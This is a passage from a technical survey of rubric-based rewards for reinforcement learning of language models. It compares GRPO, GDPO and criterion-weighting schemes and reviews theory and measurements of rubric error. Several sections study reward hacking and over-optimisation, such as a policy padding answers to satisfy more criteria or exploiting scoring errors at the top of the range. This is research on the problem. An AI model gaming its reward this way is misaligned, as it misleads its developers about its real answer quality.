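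Omitting the division by the standard deviation may also lead the model to neglect criteria with low weights. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. On a separate benchmark, averaged over five runs, the model trained with standard GRPO produced the correct format 76.33% of the time. Without the division, the figure was 0%, compared with 4.74% before training, while accuracy was only slightly lower than with standard GRPO (29.26% against 30.18%).

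The paper attributes this to instability. Another plausible explanation is that standard GRPO learns the format mostly from groups whose responses all get the same correctness score, where dividing by the standard deviation gives format differences a full-sized update. Without the division, a format difference of 1 can be outweighed by correctness differences of up to 6 in other groups. If that is right, the same amplification that magnifies judge errors also lets a policy learn minor criteria once its responses score alike on the major ones.

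### Summing first or normalising first

Liu and colleagues object mainly that standard GRPO adds the rewards together before normalising. With two responses and two yes-or-no rewards, each response can total 0, 1 or 2. The pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all give advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. (These would be −1 and +1 if the paper's standard deviation divided by $G$ instead of $G-1$.) So when the other response meets neither requirement, a response gets the same advantage for meeting both as for meeting one. This is an extreme case, because any two unequal scores give the same advantages in a group of two.

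*BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a paper on image captioning, proves a version for three or more responses and continuous rewards. With the other responses held fixed, a response's advantage depends only on the total of its separate rewards. A response with high precision and poor coverage can therefore earn the same advantage as one with poor precision and high coverage.

GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, reverses the order. It normalises each reward within the group, then adds the results:

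$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_i^{(k)}-\mathrm{mean}(r^{(k)})}{\mathrm{std}(r^{(k)})},\qquad \hat A_i=\frac{A_i-\mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)+\epsilon}$$

The first formula uses the mean and standard deviation of one group, while the second uses those of all responses in the batch, which keeps the updates from growing as developers add rewards. Before this batch step, the pair (0, 1) still gives ±0.71, but (0, 2) now gives ±1.41.

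One of the paper's examples does not work as stated. Three responses score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on another, so every total is 1 and GRPO's advantages are all zero. The paper claims that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here, but the normalised rewards are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), which add up to zero for every response. The claim can hold with three rewards. If two of four responses each meet a different criterion and the other two both meet a third, the totals tie, but GDPO slightly favours the first two because their criteria are met less often.

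GDPO is still a weighted sum. If we hold the group's statistics fixed, it replaces each weight $w_k$ with $w_k/s_k$, so it also gives some different combinations the same total. This merging is appropriate when the designer meant the trade-offs that the weights imply, because responses with equal totals should then get equal advantages.

The experiments favour GDPO, mostly by small margins. On the tool-calling task it reached 32.81% accuracy and 80.66% correct format, against 30.18% and 76.33% for GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format. In mathematics, Liu and colleagues rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. These are the results on AIME, a set of difficult competition problems:

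| Model | Accuracy: before / GRPO / GDPO | Over the length limit: before / GRPO / GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 23.1% / 29.4% | 91.5% / 10.8% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 50.2% / 53.1% | 85.6% / 2.1% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% / 54.6% / 56.9% | 71.3% / 2.5% / 0.1% |

GRPO and GDPO both made the answers much shorter and somewhat less accurate, but accuracy fell less with GDPO. On easier benchmarks the two performed similarly, and GRPO sometimes did better. With three rewards for writing code, pass rates were nearly equal, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and usually fewer overlong answers.

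There were only two or three of these rewards, and a program computed them all, so a rubric with ten criteria and a fallible judge is a different case. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) included GDPO in a comparison that used rubrics of three to five criteria. GDPO averaged 55.62 over four writing and chat benchmarks, against 54.77 for GRPO.

### Equal treatment and intended weights

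Normalising each criterion separately cancels a designer's weight if it is already part of the reward, because $(w c_i-w p)/(w s)$ equals $(c_i-p)/s$. The tool-calling task shows this on a small scale, since GDPO removes the extra influence that correctness had from its wider range. Developers have to apply the weights after normalising, as in the formula above, so that each criterion's influence equals its stated weight. In the group of 16, the rare criterion then has its intended weight of 1.0 and the common one has 0.7.

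This precision makes GDPO more sensitive to judge errors. If all 16 responses in a group should fail a criterion but the judge wrongly passes one, the error adds 3.87 times the criterion's weight to that response's advantage, before the batch step. Under GRPO, the same error is usually a small part of a total reward that also varies for other reasons. The near-tie problem therefore arises under GDPO in every criterion on which the group almost agrees.

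Changing the weights may also have little effect. Liu and colleagues lowered the weight of the length reward from 1.0 to 0.75 and 0.5 while keeping correctness at 1.0. The share of overlong AIME answers changed by at most 0.4 percentage points under GRPO and 1.3 under GDPO, and it rose clearly only when the weight was lowered to 0.25. Models learn to write short answers much more easily than correct ones, and these models reached a full length score within about 100 of 500 training steps.

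Making the length reward conditional on a correct answer, a gate of the kind described earlier, worked better than lowering the reward's weight. With this gate, the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy under GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. For a designer who regards one criterion as a precondition for another, these results support using a gate more than they support any particular set of weights.

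### Alternating between kinds of criteria

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) trains the policy on one class of criteria at a time, usually for a full pass through the data, instead of adding different kinds of criteria together. It sorts HealthBench's criteria into five classes: accuracy, completeness, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. Within each class, the reward is still a weighted average.

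They justify this with a variance-contraction theorem. Let $R_m$ be the reward for class $m$ and $\beta_m$ that class's share of the total weight, so that the ordinary score is $R=\sum_m\beta_m R_m$. The theorem assumes that every class reward has the same variance $\sigma^2$, and that the covariance between any two is below $\rho\sigma^2$ for some $\rho$ between 0 and 1. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(R)<\sigma^2\Big(\rho+(1-\rho)\sum_m\beta_m^2\Big)<\sigma^2$$

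With five equally weighted classes and $\rho=0.3$, the bound is 0.44 times the variance of a single class. In a test of this bound with 16 responses per prompt from a frozen Qwen3-4B model, the average variance was 0.10 for the combined score and between 0.16 and 0.20 for the separate classes.

The theorem is correct for raw rewards, but Lan and colleagues' training objective divides by the group's standard deviation. This restores the variance lost in averaging, so the combined score and a class score both produce advantages with a standard deviation of 1 in any group that isn't tied. Averaging can also cancel some judge errors, and it makes ties rarer, because a class with only one criterion often gets the same verdict for every response. The theorem's result depends on the classes having equal variance. If two uncorrelated classes had variances of 0.20 and 0.01, their equal average would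 have a variance of about 0.05, well above the second class's.

Training with the method did raise scores. Averaged over five seeds, it scored 0.576 against 0.556 for the ordinary sum with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, and 0.788 against 0.762 with a 14-billion-parameter one. The same model, Qwen3-32B, judged answers in both training and testing. While the policy trains on accuracy, completeness cannot make up for an inaccurate answer, which is a likelier explanation for the gain than contraction. The method also gives each class an equal number of turns, whatever its share of the points. Lan and colleagues compare it with the ordinary weighted sum rather than one with equal class weights, so the two effects are hard to separate.

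The order of the classes also mattered. A search that tried each class on 30% of the data before choosing the next one raised the 4-billion-parameter policy's score from 0.712 to 0.746. The search used every class three times, so only the order had changed.

### Reward gain imbalance

So far the judge's verdicts have counted as facts. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* considers what happens when the judge separates good from bad more sharply on some criteria than on others. Its judge gives a continuous score $D_k$, the log-probability of answering "yes" to criterion $k$ minus that of answering "no". Let $Y_k$ be 1 if the response really meets the criterion and 0 if not. Write $\mu_k^{\text{met}}$ for the judge's average score on responses that meet the criterion and $\mu_k^{\text{unmet}}$ for its average on those that don't. The reward gain is the gap between them:

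$$\Delta_k=\mu_k^{\text{met}}-\mu_k^{\text{unmet}}$$

A criterion enters the reward with an effective coefficient of $w_k\Delta_k$. For yes-or-no verdicts, the gain $\Delta_k$ is the share of satisfactory responses that the judge passes minus the share of unsatisfactory ones that it passes. If those shares are 90% and 60%, a criterion with a stated weight of 1.0 has an effective coefficient of 0.3. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the average gain for yes-or-no verdicts was 0.71.

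Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain mostly made the rankings worse when the researchers tried it using the true labels, which a developer would not normally have. On PointRubric, a dataset with a label for every criterion, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26%.

They explain this by splitting the reward difference between two responses into three parts, $R_i-R_j=B_{ij}+G_{ij}+E_{ij}$. With $K$ equally weighted criteria, $\bar\Delta$ for the average gain and $S_i$ for the number of criteria that response $i$ truly meets,

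$$B_{ij}=\frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_i-S_j)}{K},\qquad G_{ij}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_k(\Delta_k-\bar\Delta)(Y_{ik}-Y_{jk})$$

$B_{ij}$ favours the response that meets more criteria, $G_{ij}$ favours the one whose criteria the judge separates most sharply, and $E_{ij}$ contains the remaining scoring errors. Equalising the gains removes $G_{ij}$, but dividing by each gain magnifies the errors on criteria where the gain is small. Unequal gains can also help. The judge ranked 99.00% of pairs correctly when $G_{ij}$ favoured the better response and 86.44% when it favoured the worse one.

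The paper's own method, Dual-Center Clipping, limits extreme scores instead, so no single criterion can dominate the comparison between two responses. For each group, it divides all the judge's scores into a low cluster and a high cluster, finds the median of each, and moves any score outside those two medians to the nearer one.

The researchers used this as a GRPO reward for Mistral-7B, on writing prompts with 31 or 32 criteria each. Averaged over three seeds, the model's score on WritingBench, a test with its own grading model, rose from 43.32 before training to 52.24. Training with unclipped scores raised it to only 45.83, and training with scores converted to probabilities raised it to 48.53. This is strong evidence against adding up raw log-probabilities. But the GRPO comparison omits plain yes-or-no verdicts, so it is weaker evidence about the most common kind of rubric reward.

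The weights supplied with the dataset did not reliably improve rankings. Across ten combinations of judge and aggregation method, they raised the share of perfectly ranked groups in four, lowered it by less than one percentage point in another four, and left it unchanged in two.

### Weighting by variation within the group

Tyagi and colleagues address idle criteria with POW3R, a method that shifts weight towards criteria whose verdicts differ within the group. It computes a multiplier for each criterion from the standard deviation of its verdicts, relative to the weighted average for its category. It then blends the multiplier with 1, keeps it within fixed limits and smooths it over successive passes through the data. The reward is calculated by averaging the criteria within each category, then weighting the categories equally.

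This is an odd correction for GRPO, which already favours criteria that split the group. Multiplying a weight by $s_j$ makes the influence $w_j s_j^2$, so the variation counts twice. GDPO moves in the opposite direction. The two criteria from the group of 16 show the difference, ignoring POW3R's blending, limits and categories:

| Method | Influence | Weight 1.0, met by 1 of 16 | Weight 0.7, met by 8 of 16 |
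|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | $w_j s_j$ | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| GDPO | $w_j$ | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| POW3R, simplified | $w_j s_j^2$ | 0.06 | 0.18 |

Only the ratio between the last two columns matters, because later normalisation removes the overall scale. For the same reason, the 25–37% wider spread of raw rewards that Tyagi and colleagues report is not in itself a stronger signal. POW3R does have one effect that normalisation does not remove. When a reward gives every category an equal share, idle criteria use up part of their category's share, and moving weight away from them restores the influence of the active criteria in that category.

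The results are mixed. Tyagi and colleagues' method won 24 of 30 comparisons against other ways of combining the same verdicts and reached the same level in 2.5 to 4 times fewer training steps. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that its method scored 0.9 points above ordinary GRPO, averaged over its benchmarks, while DIVA, a rival method that weights criteria by variance, scored 0.7 points below GRPO. In Shen and colleagues' comparison, POW3R averaged 52.98, below GRPO's 54.77.

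MatrixReward, Shen and colleagues' own method, considers duplication as well as variation. The judge compares every pair of responses on every criterion, which gives each response a win rate per criterion. The method then computes

$$d_k=\sigma_k\sum_{\ell\ne k}(1-\rho_{k\ell})$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the rescaled win rates on criterion $k$ and $\rho_{k\ell}$ is their correlation with those on criterion $\ell$. Dividing each $d_k$ by the total gives the weights. With two identical criteria and one unrelated one, all equally variable, the weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, so the duplicates count as one criterion. A criterion that runs against the others gets extra weight, which is useful if it captures a neglected quality and harmful if it is badly written.

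The method blends these weights with the rubric's weights, using a least-squares formula that favours the more uneven set. As a result, when the designer gives every criterion the same weight, the designer's weights have no effect, even though equal weights may be a deliberate choice.

With a Qwen3-8B policy, MatrixReward averaged 63.02, while the same method using only the rubric's weights averaged 60.24. Most of MatrixReward's lead over GRPO comes from having the judge compare responses in pairs. When the judge scored them separately, the average fell to 57.86. Pairwise judging also takes more computation, since eight responses and five criteria require 140 comparisons, against 40 separate verdicts.

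*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* uses "variance-aware" for rewards that preserve partial credit and adjust for the number of criteria, so it is not another method of this kind, despite its title. The rewards are meant to prevent ties among a group's scores. On 500 heart-related HealthBench questions, accuracy rose from 0.362 for the original Qwen3-14B model to 0.502 for the trained model, and F1 rose from 0.532 to 0.668. The trained model had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, so these gains don't isolate the effect of the reward.

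The main objection to weighting by variation is that the criterion that best separates the current responses may not be the most important one. An essential safety criterion that 15 of 16 responses meet has little variation, while a preference about headings that splits the group in half has the maximum. A judge that guesses at random on a criterion will also pass about half the responses, so these methods can give the most weight to the criterion the judge scores least reliably. Shen and colleagues similarly report that weights based only on the spread of win rates are sensitive to judge noise.

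*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) offers some evidence for including importance in the weights. It used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Weights meant to reflect importance raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, by 40.87% over the starting model, compared with 14.12% for equal weights. Gunjal and colleagues found no harm from dropping their importance labels, so the benefit probably depends on the rubrics and on how well the weights are chosen.

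These formulas describe the signal that reaches the policy once the rubric and the verdicts are fixed, so they can't show whether the rubric contains the right criteria. Much of the evidence for POW3R and alternating training has the same limitation, because it consists of higher scores on the same kind of rubric. If no criterion mentions a dangerous drug interaction, an answer that overlooks it is not penalized under GRPO, GDPO or any other weighting of that rubric.

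## Theory of why maximising an imperfect reward can lower quality

A rubric that omits a dangerous drug interaction is an imperfect proxy, but training on it may still improve the answers. The effect on quality depends on the kind of error in the proxy and on how strongly training maximises the proxy reward.

### When two rewards are hackable

Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the average true reward that a policy $\pi$ earns and $J_2(\pi)$ for its average proxy reward. In the definition by Skalse and colleagues, the two rewards are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

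$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

Whether a proxy reward is hackable depends on the set of policies being compared. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses of quality 0, 1 and 2, and a crude rubric scores them 0, 0 and 1. Among policies that always write the same response, these rewards are unhackable, because the rubric never scores a worse response above a better one. But a language model can write different responses to the same prompt. A policy that writes the best response 40% of the time and the worst 60% of the time has an average score of 0.4 and an average quality of 0.8. A policy that always writes the middle response has a higher quality, 1, but a lower score, 0.

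Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the set of policies contains all probabilistic policies and neither reward is constant, the two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically. For a single prompt, the proxy would have to be a rescaled and shifted version of the true quality, which no real rubric is. Restricting the set to policies that already score near the maximum doesn't solve the problem.

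For finite sets of policies, however, some imperfect but unhackable proxy nearly always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original statement of this result, which fails when there are only two policies, because a proxy that ranks one above the other either matches the true reward's ranking or reverses it. Neither theorem fits a language model neatly. Its weights vary continuously, but it has far fewer weights than there are texts it might have to continue, so its possible policies are a small subset of all policies. Skalse and colleagues give examples of such intermediate sets, some of which allow an imperfect but unhackable proxy and some of which don't.

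Training on a hackable proxy may still be safe. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, because the only policy the proxy misranks may be one that training would never find, such as a dishwashing agent that solves climate change. The definition in *Correlated Proxies* is closer to what a developer worries about. It compares the trained policy with a base policy and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under the base policy.

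### Quality plus an independent error

The simplest model of an imperfect reward treats the proxy $U$ as quality $V$ plus an error $X$. Let both be normally distributed with mean zero, and let the error be independent of quality. A response with proxy reward $u$ then has an expected quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}\,u$$

If quality and error have equal variances, the expected quality is $u/2$. If the error's standard deviation is three times that of quality, its variance is nine times as large and the expected quality is $u/10$. Picking the top scorer from a group of 16 still helps in both cases, giving a response whose quality is on average 1.25 standard deviations above the mean in the first case and 0.56 in the second.

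Gao and colleagues, who give a version of this formula, point out that it implies quality keeps rising with the proxy score, but more slowly than the proxy score itself. In their own experiments, true scores eventually fell, so some assumption must have been wrong. They mainly blame extremal Goodhart, where a relationship that held for ordinary responses fails for unusual ones. For example, longer answers may be better up to a point, while the reward keeps favouring length beyond it.

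Selecting for a higher reward can lower quality even when the reward's error is unbiased. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a case where quality follows a standard normal distribution. Middling responses, with quality between −1 and 1, are scored with an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 2. All others are scored without error. Responses that score above 1 have an average quality of about 0.74, but those that score above 3 average only about 0.34, because nearly all of them are middling responses with large positive errors. As the threshold rises further, the average tends to 1, the top of the noisy range, and not to 0 as the paper states. With either limit, selection misses the excellent responses.

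### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Kwa and colleagues focus mainly on errors that are occasionally enormous. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. Their theorem concerns the KL penalty, which is meant to limit the damage from a faulty reward. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, then some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence from the starting policy arbitrarily close to zero.

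The proof constructs the policy by choosing a high threshold $t$ and raising the share of responses scoring above it to $c/t$. Those responses add at least about $c$ to the average score. The table gives the KL divergence at $c=10$ for a tail that shrinks like $t^{-3}$ and for an exponential tail.

| Threshold | Share of responses above it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
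| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

When the score has a heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain in score with almost no penalty by using rarer and more extreme responses. If the heavy tail comes from the error, average quality ends up no better than before training, which is why the paper calls the outcome catastrophic. If the tails are light and the error is independent of quality, the quality of the best-scoring policy rises without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty, provided quality itself has no upper bound.

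The theorem proves that such policies exist, but the paper acknowledges that training may well not find them. It also tests two open reward models for heavy tails and mostly finds none. The highest-scoring text constructed for one of them was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add over 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Since light-tailed, independent errors can't make quality fall, the paper suggests that the declines Gao and colleagues saw came from errors that depend on quality.

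### Scores that stop at 1

A rubric score between 0 and 1 cannot have a heavy tail, and Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe they describe. Their result therefore does not apply to such rubrics. But the bound only limits how large a scoring error can be. A padded answer can still score 1.0 while a better one scores 0.9, and GRPO would then reinforce the padded answer.

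Because the score has an upper limit, the near-ties discussed earlier also become more common as the policy improves. Suppose the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 throughout training. By the formula above, when true rubric scores within a group have a standard deviation of 0.15, nine tenths of any lead in score is real. That share falls to half when the standard deviation of true scores is 0.05, and to one tenth when it is about 0.017. GRPO's updates are about the same size in all three cases.

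Random scoring errors at this stage mostly waste training. Quality falls only if the features that still separate the scores make answers worse. For example, padding can satisfy one more criterion while making the answer worse for the reader.

*RuACT* measured how often criteria saturate, meaning that every response in a group meets them. During GRPO training of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Gunjal and colleagues' medical data, this happened in 35.69% of about 123,000 cases. A separate judge then graded responses from the untrained model on a continuous scale and found some difference in quality for 71% of the saturated criteria. That figure includes tiny differences, and the judge is itself a language model. Still, splitting saturated criteria into finer ones raised the reward's agreement with an independent judge from 57.74% to 60.77%, which suggests that the coarse criteria missed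 some information about quality, though perhaps not much.

It is less clear that saturation gets steadily worse. In the *RuACT* run, the share of criteria that all or none of the responses met stayed near 60% at every checkpoint. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to write both the answers and the rubrics, and measured the share of groups in which all the rewards were equal. That share stayed between 27% and 32% up to step 800, then rose to 44% at step 1,000. Saturation may not be the whole cause of the rise, because the share of validly formatted rubrics also fell from 95% to 82% over those last 200 steps, and the result comes from one run checked on 100 prompts.

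### Errors among the best responses

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest attempt to turn this kind of theory into a way of writing rubrics. It starts from the policy that best trades off proxy reward against KL divergence. This policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the proxy reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. A smaller $\beta$ means more optimisation.

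Their theorem rests on two assumptions. The first is that quality under the starting policy is uniform between 0 and 1, so a quality of 0.9 means a response better than 90% of what the policy wrote before training. The second is that the proxy is some function $f$ of quality with the same uniform distribution, so it may shuffle the responses but not bunch them together. The KL divergence then depends only on $\beta$, however wrong the proxy is, and the expected quality is a weighted average:

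$$\mathbb{E}[V]=\int_0^1 q(u)\,w(u)\,du$$

Here $q(u)$ is the true quality of a response with proxy reward $u$. The weight $w(u)$ is proportional to $e^{u/\beta}$, scaled so that the weights total 1. This exponential weight makes mistakes at the top count for far more than mistakes at the bottom. At $\beta=0.1$, the top tenth of scores carries 63% of the weight. Putting numbers into the formula gives these expected qualities:

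| Proxy | $\beta=0.3$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.03$ | Limit as $\beta\to0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Worst tenth in reverse order | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Best tenth in reverse order | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Best 40% in reverse order | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The values in the last two rows rise and then fall, which is a small example of over-optimisation. Zhang and colleagues also find that a proxy that ranks the best 10% correctly and misgrades everything else soon comes close to the ideal curve.

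The table also shows that the damage is mild. Reversing the best tenth lowers quality by at most ten percentile points, and the policy still ends up far better than it started. Worse outcomes require errors that the theorem leaves out. Since the proxy depends only on quality, two equally good answers always get the same score, so the theorem cannot represent padding. The second assumption also excludes saturation, because a saturated rubric gives many responses the same top score. If the best 20% all tied at the top, a policy pushed to the limit would write them in their original proportions, and its quality would level off at 0.9.

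Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study the path of training instead of its endpoint. In their model, a wrong reward for a response that the starting policy almost never writes has a negligible effect for at least a limited time. Other errors can help. Training can get stuck for very long periods on mediocre responses that are more likely than excellent ones, so a reward that scores the mediocre ones too low can speed up progress. They also show that partial credit, which rubrics often give, can do harm if the starting policy is much more likely to produce partly correct answers than fully correct ones. Their proofs assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a much simpler policy than a neural network, though they report supporting experiments with real language models.

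### Writing criteria that separate excellent from good

If accuracy at the top matters most, the rubric needs criteria that tell excellent answers from merely good ones. Zhang and colleagues have GPT-4.1 draft a rubric from the prompt alone, with weights from 1 to 3, then refine it in rounds:

1. Score a pool of responses from other models with the current rubric and take the top two.
2. Show both to GPT-4.1, ask what distinguishes them, and have it add, rewrite, split or delete criteria accordingly.

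In their worked example, two responses correctly diagnose a clot in a vein behind the eye and tie at 18 out of 20. The refined rubric gives points for recommending urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis and for noting that other cranial nerves may be affected, and the first response wins 25 to 22 out of 27. As printed, though, that response doesn't mention the other nerves. It also gets 3 points for explaining the pain near the patient's nose, which it doesn't do. The printed responses may be abridged, but if they are complete, the first should score 21 and lose to the second. Even with a sharper rubric, the ranking of the best responses can depend on one or two scoring decisions.

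The training runs used Qwen3-8B-Base as the policy, with 16 responses per prompt and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The "good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the "diverse" ones from 16 leading models.

| Training | Health: wins | HealthBench | Finance: wins | PRBench-Finance |
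|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 0.172 | 5.8% | 0.174 |
| Imitating great responses | 25.8% | 0.300 | 26.0% | 0.222 |
| Rubric from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% | 0.269 |
| Refined on 1 good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% | 0.269 |
| Refined on 1 great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% | 0.284 |
| Refined on 4 great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% | 0.296 |
| Refined on 4 great, diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% | 0.302 |

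Two sets of general prompts gave the same ordering, with smaller gaps. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the wins, so some of the gain could reflect its biases. The researchers used one model for both roles to keep disagreement between the rubric writer and the judge out of the comparison. The two benchmarks are a better check because they use criteria written by experts, and their results mostly agree. The gain from diversity is small everywhere except in health.

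In longer runs, policies trained on the unrefined rubric, or on one refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined in both wins and benchmark scores. Policies trained on the fully refined rubrics also declined, but much later.

To test the explanation, the researchers checked how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two responses was better. On pairs from the stronger Qwen3-8B, agreement rose from 40.3% for the unrefined rubric to 49.2% for the one refined with four pairs of great responses. On pairs from the weaker base model, it rose only from 66.2% to 68.9%. This fits the theory, but ties counted as wrong, so a longer rubric could raise agreement just by producing fewer ties.

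### How large is the error?

These results all take the error as given, so they cannot be used to determine how wrong a particular rubric is. The normal model requires the error's variance, the result from Kwa and colleagues requires its tail, and the result from Zhang and colleagues requires the whole function $f$.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the normal model to estimate, from a reward's accuracy on pairs of responses, how much training on it should improve true quality. In that model, a proxy that ranks 75% of pairs correctly has an error as large as the variation in quality, which is the $u/2$ case. At 60% accuracy, about a tenth of any gain in the proxy is real. But measuring accuracy requires knowing which response in each pair is better, and the estimate holds only for responses like those in the test. The rubric that agreed with GPT-4.1 on 66.2% of the base model's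 pairs agreed on only 40.3% of a better model's, so accuracy measured before training may be a poor guide to the trained policy.

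## Measurement studies of what rubric scores capture

Researchers can measure part of a rubric's error without training a policy. They can read the criteria to see what the rubric leaves out, and compare a judge's verdicts with those of stronger judges or human experts to see how often the judge misapplies them.

### What a single criterion can check

A criterion for factual correctness can name one fact or cover the whole answer. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, one criterion requires the response to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy. The criterion supplies the fact, so the judge only has to find it in the text. Another criterion requires "no medically incorrect statements or internal contradictions", so the judge must examine every claim and know enough medicine to spot the false ones.

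An answer can pass every check on a named fact and still contain a made-up drug interaction. The blanket check also covers made-up claims, but its yes-or-no verdict is the same for one error as for ten. When Mahmoud and colleagues have judges rate responses without a rubric, they use a seven-point scale. A response with one or two minor errors gets a 5, and one with five or more false claims gets a 1.

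Rubrics capture completeness best, because the writer can name each item and the judge needs little knowledge to look for it. But under the same paper's grading instructions, a criterion that introduces its items with "such as" or "including" counts as met even if the response mentions only one of them. A topic that the writer forgot to include has no effect on the score.

A grader needs no medical knowledge to check whether a response tells the user to see a doctor, but needs a great deal to judge whether the rest of the advice is safe for that patient. Reasoning criteria vary in the same way. The sodium bicarbonate rubric requires the response to show that 40 × 65 × 0.3 equals 780, and a small model can find that line. Judging whether the conclusion follows from the steps is harder, and a valid argument that takes another route may earn no points.

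Relevance and conciseness are properties of the whole response. A program can count words, but a judge has to decide which ones the reader needed. Every criterion that checks whether a response includes something creates an incentive for the policy to add more text. Whether a response meets a style criterion such as "jargon-free language that a layperson can understand" also depends on the reader.

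A list of separate criteria mostly fails to measure coherence. A response that states the right facts in a muddled order will get the same verdicts on those facts as a well-organized explanation. Gunjal and colleagues include logical coherence among the qualities a rubric should cover, but a judge would have to assess the answer as a whole to score it, and rubrics are meant to break up that kind of judgement.

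### More weight on what to include than on what to avoid

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria, written for 500 prompts, by what each one tells the judge to check. The criteria came from RubricHub, the automatically written collection described earlier. The researchers sorted HealthBench's criteria in the same way. These are the shares of total weight:

| What the judge checks | RubricHub | HealthBench |
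|---|---|---|
| A specific statement appears | 49.4% | 31.6% |
| Several named items appear | 17.9% | 12.6% |
| A topic appears | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| Safety advice appears | 8.4% | 18.6% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 8.6% |
| **All presence criteria** | **90.2%** | **76.1%** |
| The response's claims are true | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| Something unwanted is absent | 5.0% | 14.7% |
| **All absence criteria** | **8.6%** | **22.5%** |
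| Other | 1.1% | 1.4% |

RubricHub partly accounts for truth, since over half of the 90.2% share is for specific statements, and a response that gets the statement wrong should fail. But the rubrics mostly lack a way to deduct points for false claims that no criterion mentions.

The categories are also debatable, because the paper counts all style criteria as presence criteria, though a response satisfies "jargon-free" by leaving jargon out. Moving every style criterion to the other group would still leave RubricHub with about 79% presence criteria and 20% in the other group. HealthBench has a more even split partly because its physicians wrote criteria with negative points.

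Presence criteria are easier to write than pitfall criteria because a good answer contains a limited number of important facts, and a reference answer often supplies them. The number of possible errors is unlimited. For the sodium bicarbonate question, one criterion can require a dose of about 150 mEq, but a list of errors would have to cover every wrong dose, as well as wrong intervals, wrong drugs and invented contraindications. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that writing good pitfall criteria requires predicting a model's most common or serious mistakes, which often takes human intuition and expertise. Those mistakes may also change as training changes the policy.

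Pitfall criteria are meant to penalise faults, and they make up 13.1% of the criteria in the medical data. But any pitfall that begins "Does not mention" penalises an omission, so it checks whether the response includes something, as a presence criterion does.

Because of this imbalance, a policy can gain most of the points by adding material, and in later training runs the gains came from presence criteria.

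### Nine ways a rubric can fail

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) classify faults in rubrics in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*. Experts wrote critiques of 85 rubrics, a language model proposed categories from the critiques, and the experts revised the categories over four rounds. The examples below follow the paper's, with the rigid one slightly adapted.

| Fault | Example |
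|---|---|
| Subjective language | Points for a "clear and sufficiently detailed" summary, with no explanation of either term |
| Ungrounded verification | Points for correct totals on 30 invoices, with no answer key |
| Non-atomic | One ten-point item for being clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging |
| Missing criteria | The prompt asks for a 200-word email with a subject line, and the rubric checks only tone, grammar and spelling |
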